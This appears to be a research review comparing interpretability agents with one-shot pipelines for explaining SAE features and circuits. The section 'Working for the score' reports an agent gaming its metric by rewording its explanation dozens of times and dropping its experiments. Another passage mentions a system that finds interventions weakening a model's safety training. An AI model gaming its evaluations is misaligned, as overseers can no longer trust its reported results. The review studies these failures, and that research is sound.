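Testing on known programs prevents an agent from reciting remembered answers, but it can still guess. On 31 of the circuits, the researchers gave the general coding agent Claude Code the same information as HyVE and let it choose its own method. It identified the task just as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four, it never loaded the model and worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs. For example, someone who sees "2, 4, 6" become "6, 12, 18" can guess that the program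 multiplies by the length of the list. The descriptions of individual components are a better test, and HyVE scored higher on those.

These circuits average about two components each, so the researchers also tried HyVE on a Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers. It has ten components, including some that look important under the logit lens but have little effect when researchers intervene on them. The description of this circuit appeared after the backbone models' reported training cutoffs.

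Claude described eight of the ten components correctly and the other two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right. Gemini, which had written the best explanations on the small circuits, got one right and seven wrong. It often credited a component with producing the answer because the answer appeared in that component's logit-lens output, a mistake the patching step is supposed to prevent. The ranking means little because it is based on one circuit.

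### Asking questions about an attribution graph

A circuit of attention heads is a coarse description because a single head may do several things. An attribution graph uses features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds one by replacing the model's MLP blocks with a transcoder, a network that imitates the blocks' computation using sparse features like those of an SAE. It then traces which features contributed to the output on one prompt, and which earlier features contributed to those. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph should lead from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin".

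Such a graph can contain hundreds of features and takes one to two hours to label by hand. Fixed pipelines can do some of this work. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by which input words affect them and which outputs they affect, then has language models describe each group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) simply gives GPT-5 mini a description of each feature and asks it to form the groups. This method found a group for the middle step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and it costs about five cents for a small graph. But it doesn't use the connections between features, and on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to show how the model was calculating.

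Circuit Oracle (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), presented at two workshops in the summer of 2026, is a group of agents that answers a question about the subject model in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The agents follow the graph's connections from one feature to the features that influenced it.

Suppose a classifier reads a model's activations and predicts that a biography describes a nurse. An agent could start from that prediction and look up the features that contributed most. If one responds to hospitals, that supports the prediction. If another responds to "she", the agent can trace it back to the pronouns in the text and report that the classifier relies on gender. A pipeline that labels the whole graph would also find the feature for "she", but somebody would still have to read the labels and work out why the classifier predicted a nurse.

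Each kind of question has its own written instructions, called a skill, and its own tools. Some tools steer features, so the agents can test a conclusion by intervening on the model. Unlike an activation oracle, the system doesn't require training a new model.

Tan and colleagues evaluated the system on three tasks: detecting spurious features in classifiers of this kind, uncovering a secret word that a model had learned not to reveal, and finding interventions that weaken a model's safety training. On each task, it matched or beat methods designed for that task.

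Those rival methods did not use the attribution graph, so the results suggest that the graph contains useful information and that agents can extract it. They don't show that following the graph step by step is the best way to extract it. A more direct comparison would give a language model the groups from a fixed pipeline and the same question. The secret-word task may also be easier than a real investigation, because researchers implanted the secret, and implanted behaviours can leave clues that natural ones don't.

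## Whether running experiments beats explaining in one pass

To test whether experiments improve explanations, researchers have to give an agent and a one-shot pipeline the same components to explain. Parkhamchuk and Payne did this for SAE features, and their agent scored slightly lower than the pipeline. They did the work in the autumn 2025 cohort of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a mentoring programme, and described it on LessWrong.

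### What goes wrong in one pass

The pipeline was Delphi, EleutherAI's program for writing one-shot explanations from text that activates a feature.

Two tests then score the explanation. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and predicts which of several sentences activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads sentences with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. For example, if the explanation is "stop" after a negative contraction, the model should answer yes for "I don't stop for lunch" in detection, but no in fuzzing if "lunch" is the highlighted token. Guessing scores about 50% on either test.

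Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They wanted each explanation to be short, to have clear limits, and to cover most of the text that activates the feature, including text that activates it only weakly. It also had to mention any clear effect on the output. By these standards, 19 of the 50 (38%) failed:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
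- Seven described the input, although the feature's main role seemed to be predicting the next token.
- Three were hard to read. One used 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, when a 14-word description of dates and times in formal event announcements would have done.
- Two were wrong. Delphi said that one feature responded to short substrings, when it responds to tokens ending in "u".

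With a sample of 50, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%.

### An agent with tools for each failure

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which also wrote Delphi's explanations and did the scoring. To find the right scope for an explanation, the agent could look at text from the whole range of activations and at similar text that did not activate the feature. It could also test a hypothesis with texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, pairs that differ only in the suspected cause, and edge cases meant to break the hypothesis. When one feature seemed to respond to "video", the agent tested sentences about music videos and found that the feature responded to recorded evidence, not to videos in general.

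For features that mainly affect the output, the agent could see which tokens they promote and steer the model. It could also score a draft explanation and revise it, and save notes to read before writing its final answer.

These tools helped with some of the features that Delphi had explained badly. For example, Delphi described one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responded to nouns related to television. The agent's explanations were also typically shorter and easier to read.

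### The agent, Delphi and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the agent with Delphi on 27 features. They also had experts in mechanistic interpretability explain the same features on Neuronpedia, where the experts could try their own prompts and steer the model.

| Source of the explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features where it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
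| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The embedding score measures how close the explanation is in meaning to the activating text, so no language model has to apply the explanation as a rule.

The post's summary reports 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the 58% is the experts' detection score, while the other two figures are averages. The experts were 14 points behind the agent on the average, not 24, and 23 points behind on detection alone.

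Delphi's lead over the agent is too small to mean much with 27 features. The agent's failure to do better is more surprising, since its tools addressed known weaknesses of Delphi.

### Working for the score

The agent often stopped experimenting and tried to raise its score by rewording its explanation. In one run, it tested four theories over five rounds, then rewrote its explanation 45 times without investigating further, which raised its score by 2%.

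The agent also lost track of its findings in long runs, which used 60,000 to 350,000 tokens. Several times, it reached a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. It consistently did better when it read its saved notes before answering.

The agent rarely used steering, although about 15% of the features needed an explanation of their output. Detection and fuzzing scores measure only whether an explanation predicts activations, so the agent gained nothing by finding out how a feature affects the output. For one feature, a human expert's explanation that it predicts a next token related to applications scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

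The Delphi paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduces a possible remedy, intervention scoring, which evaluates explanations of what happens when researchers intervene on a feature. An agent trying to raise this score would have had a reason to steer. The paper reports that intervention scoring can explain features that other methods miss.

As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. They also wrote a simple script that tried several ways of explaining a feature and kept whichever scored highest, and it beat both Delphi and the agent. They concluded that everything they tried tended towards gaming the scores instead of producing better explanations.

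### How a fuller explanation lost 38 points

One of the 27 features responds to the phrase "so far". Delphi's explanation gave only that phrase and scored 97.5% on detection. A human expert noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates it. The expert's explanation scored 59%.

Taken literally, the expert's explanation covers every sentence that Delphi's covers and adds two phrases. Delphi's explanation led to the wrong answer on only 2.5% of the test sentences, so the extra phrases must have been rare in the test, and including them could have corrected very few answers.

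The lost 38 points therefore probably come from the scorer misapplying the explanation. The expert named "so", "thus" and "to" as the activating words, each within a particular phrase. A large share of English sentences contain "to", so a scorer that overlooked the phrases would mark all of them as activating and end up not far above 50%. Parkhamchuk and Payne also think these qualifications caused the scorer's errors.

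Another of the experts' explanations scored 30.5% on detection, although it had worked in manual tests. A useless explanation should score about 50%, so the scorer was wrong more often than chance, which again suggests that it misread the explanation.

### A weak agent or a limit to the scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the agent may have done no better than Delphi because it wasn't good enough, or because both methods had nearly reached a ceiling on the scores. They regard the experts' low scores as weak evidence for a ceiling, and suspect that the features themselves cause it. Many features have no clean one-sentence explanation, because more than 98% of their activations are weaker and much noisier than the exemplars.

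However, a ceiling wouldn't explain why the experts' explanations scored 16 points below Delphi's. If Delphi had reached the highest possible score, a better explanation would score about the same. The low scores suggest that detection and fuzzing penalise some of the qualities that make an explanation good. The script's success also shows that neither Delphi nor the agent had reached the limit.

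The differences between features are better evidence for a ceiling. The best average score was 91.6% for features with at least half of their total activation on a single token, and 76.7% for features with less than a tenth on any one token. But the lower-scoring features could either be hard to explain or have worse explanations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from EleutherAI, points out that scores of this kind generally make it difficult to separate the quality of an explanation from the interpretability of the feature.

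Explanations of at least some difficult features seem to be improvable. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports that its agents predicted the activations of hard-to-explain features with 7.7% greater accuracy than existing automatic methods. One of these features had looked meaningless to the researchers, but the agents found that it activates on tokens expressing conceptual parallels.

The agent was clearly weak in some respects, but the scoring looks like the bigger problem because it discouraged the agent from running the experiments it was built for. A stronger model could rescore the same explanations to check this. If the experts' scores rose to Delphi's level, the original scorer was at fault.

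### Eleven systems and their baselines

Other comparisons have given more favourable results. The table also includes the system from *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which explains neurons in language models. It repeatedly revises its explanations using only their scores and writes no new test inputs, so it helps separate the value of experiments from the value of repeated attempts.

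Where the last column gives two figures, the first is for the system that experiments or revises.

| System and subject | Baseline | Measure | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIND's agent, concept functions | One-shot, same ten inputs | Picking the matching example | 200 functions | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| FIND's agent, relation functions | One-shot, same ten inputs | Picking the matching example | 75 functions | 0.92 / 0.74 |
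| MAIA, vision neurons | CLIP-Dissect | Activation on generated images | 300 neurons | About equal on two models, ahead on one |
| MAIA, biased classifier | GPT-4V's captions of exemplars | Accuracy after choosing neurons | 50 neurons | 83.7% / 69.0% |
| SAIA, biased vision models | One-shot captions | Closeness to the right answer | 130 models | Preferred about 60% of the time |
| SAGE, SAE features (Han and colleagues) | One-shot, same exemplars | New sentences that activate the feature | 120 features | 0.59 / 0.30 |
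| SAGE, the same features | One-shot, same exemplars | Correlation on existing text | 120 features | 0.71 / 0.64 |
| *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, SAE features | Existing automatic methods | Prediction accuracy | Difficult features | 7.7% higher |
| InterpAgent, SAE features | Its own first label | Rank on seven measures | 60 to 1,600 features per backbone | A revision ranked first for 64–83% |
| DAFI, effects of SAE features (Liu and colleagues) | Token Change | Output score | 100 features | 66.7% / 27.8% |
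| SPAR agent, SAE features (Parkhamchuk and Payne) | Delphi | Detection, fuzzing and embedding | 27 features | 81.6% / 83.8% |
| Circuit agent (Haklay and colleagues) | One-shot, results from all the tools | Match with published accounts | 6 circuits | About equal |
| HyVE, known programs (Khan and colleagues) | HyVE without its testing stage | Naming the right task | 84 circuits | 83% / 69% with Gemini |
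| NeuronScope, neurons | Its own first labels | Correlation on existing text | 2,400 neurons | 0.55 / 0.47 |

Counting wins in this table would be misleading because the studies differ in what the baseline received, what the score rewards, whether the system could see its score, and how much compute each side used.

### What the baseline receives

A one-shot method does well when someone has already run useful experiments for it. Haklay and colleagues gave their one-shot method attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts, and activation patching results for ten randomly chosen alternative prompts. It matched an agent that chose its own experiments. FIND's one-shot method received two words related to the concept and eight unrelated ones, and it tied with the agent on concepts.

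The baselines for SAGE and InterpAgent were given only text that strongly activated the feature. Such examples can't show which similar text fails to activate it, so the agents may have done better partly because only they had counterexamples.

A pipeline can supply counterexamples without an agent. Ma and colleagues, who found that explanations tend to be too broad, search for sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. A one-shot method given such sentences would be a fairer baseline for SAGE. If SAGE still did better, its advantage would have to come from choosing its own tests or reasoning about the results in stages.

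This can't explain every result, though. Delphi also wrote its explanations from activating examples alone, yet it matched an agent that saw both kinds.

### What the score rewards

The choice of score explains more of the disagreement. The clearest evidence comes from SAGE, where Han and colleagues tested the same explanations in two ways. SAGE had a large lead when a language model had to write new sentences from the explanations, but only a small lead when the test used existing text.

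Existing text often doesn't distinguish a rough explanation from a precise one. Detection and fuzzing have the same limitation if their sentences come from an ordinary dataset.

Experiments also seem to improve explanations of what a feature does more than explanations of what activates it. Liu and colleagues compared DAFI's first explanations of 250 features with its final ones. The output score improved for 70% of the features. The input scores measure whether a feature activates on the right text and whether it stays inactive on similar text, and the weaker of the two improved for only 35%. DAFI had access to both input and output scores when choosing which version to keep, so that access probably doesn't explain the difference.

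DAFI's largest lead over Token Change was in the earliest layer tested, where DAFI scored 0.64 on output and Token Change scored 0.11. In layer 24, close to the end of the model, DAFI scored 0.73 and Token Change scored 0.46. Both methods intervene on the feature, but Token Change follows a fixed procedure, so this comparison shows the value of choosing and revising interventions.

MAIA's best result, on the biased dog classifier, also depended on new inputs, because the exemplars couldn't separate the breed from the background. But MAIA did only about as well as CLIP-Dissect on two of three models, even though that test used new images. A score that rewards new inputs lets an agent do better only if its experiments find something the baseline missed.

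### When the system can see its score

A system that can see its score may raise it by choosing wording that suits the scorer. For example, NeuronScope writes eight candidate explanations per round, for up to five rounds, for each concept that a neuron seems to respond to, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Liu, Miao and colleagues found that this raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations from 0.47 to 0.55.

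That gain of 0.08 is close to the 0.07 that SAGE gained on a similar measure by running experiments. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different components and texts, but it suggests that SAGE's gain in predictive accuracy isn't in itself evidence that running experiments helps.

Part of such a gain can also be luck. If 40 equally good explanations had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.04, the highest score would typically be about 0.09 above the average. Testing the highest-scoring explanation on new text would remove this advantage.

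InterpAgent has a similar problem, since it uses the same seven measures to guide revisions and to choose the winner. Even so, its revisions won about as often as expected by chance, or less often.

The SPAR result is more striking because the agent could score its wording as often as it liked and still didn't beat Delphi. The circuit agent, which never saw its scores, also only tied.

### Costs and unequal budgets

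The SPAR agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Explaining all of the roughly 16,000 features in the SAE that Parkhamchuk and Payne studied would cost about $6,000 to $28,000, and every layer of the model has SAEs like it. The two researchers gave the agent a fixed set of tools instead of a notebook because they expected free-form code to be slower and more expensive.

InterpAgent is much cheaper with a small backbone model. With GPT-4o mini, labeling an SAE of the same size would cost about $100, compared with about $3 for one-shot labels. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* estimates a cost of $0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4. This may be too low, because the same calculation gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of the measured cost. If the GPT-5.4 estimate is off by the same factor, the true cost would be about $0.40 per feature, close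 to the low end for the SPAR agent.

None of the studies that report costs gave a one-shot method the same budget as the agent. The one-shot method could have written about 23 labels with the tokens that InterpAgent used on one feature. A fair test would have the one-shot method write that many labels, use one set of texts to pick the best one, and compare that label with the agent's on a different set.

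The closest comparison at equal token use is between two agents, Claude Code and DAFI. Liu and colleagues told Claude Code not to start new rounds once it had used as many tokens as DAFI did per feature. Because it always finished its current round, it used 3.1 million tokens per feature, compared with DAFI's 0.76 million. Even so, it produced a passing explanation for only two of 25 features. With no limit, it produced passing explanations for 19, using a median of 8.7 million tokens per feature and a maximum of 53 million. The comparison shows that agents differ greatly in how efficiently they use experiments, but not whether one-shot labels would have been a better use of the tokens.

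In its developers' tests, SAIA outperformed the best of ten simpler agents. This is good evidence that its self-evaluation adds something beyond repeated attempts, but again both sides ran experiments. The SPAR script is the best example of repeated attempts without experiments, and it beat the agent on the scores it used to choose among its attempts. Parkhamchuk and Payne don't report the script's cost.

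### Whether stronger models will change the result

The SPAR agent might forget less and fixate less on its score with a stronger backbone model than Claude Haiku 4.5. Tan and colleagues tested much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on finding SAE features by experiment. Models with greater general ability tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between their results and an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But their benchmark has no one-shot baseline, so it can't show whether stronger models gain more from experimenting.

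Stronger models also write better explanations in one pass, as He and colleagues found, so an agent built on a newer model has to beat a better baseline.

In FIND, experimenting helped GPT-4 much more than GPT-3.5 on relations, and it made little difference for the Llama-2 models. This suggests that a model has to be fairly capable before experiments help it much. But in the 2026 study by Khan and colleagues, the testing stage helped GPT-5.4 less than Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably because so much of GPT-5.4's code failed to run.
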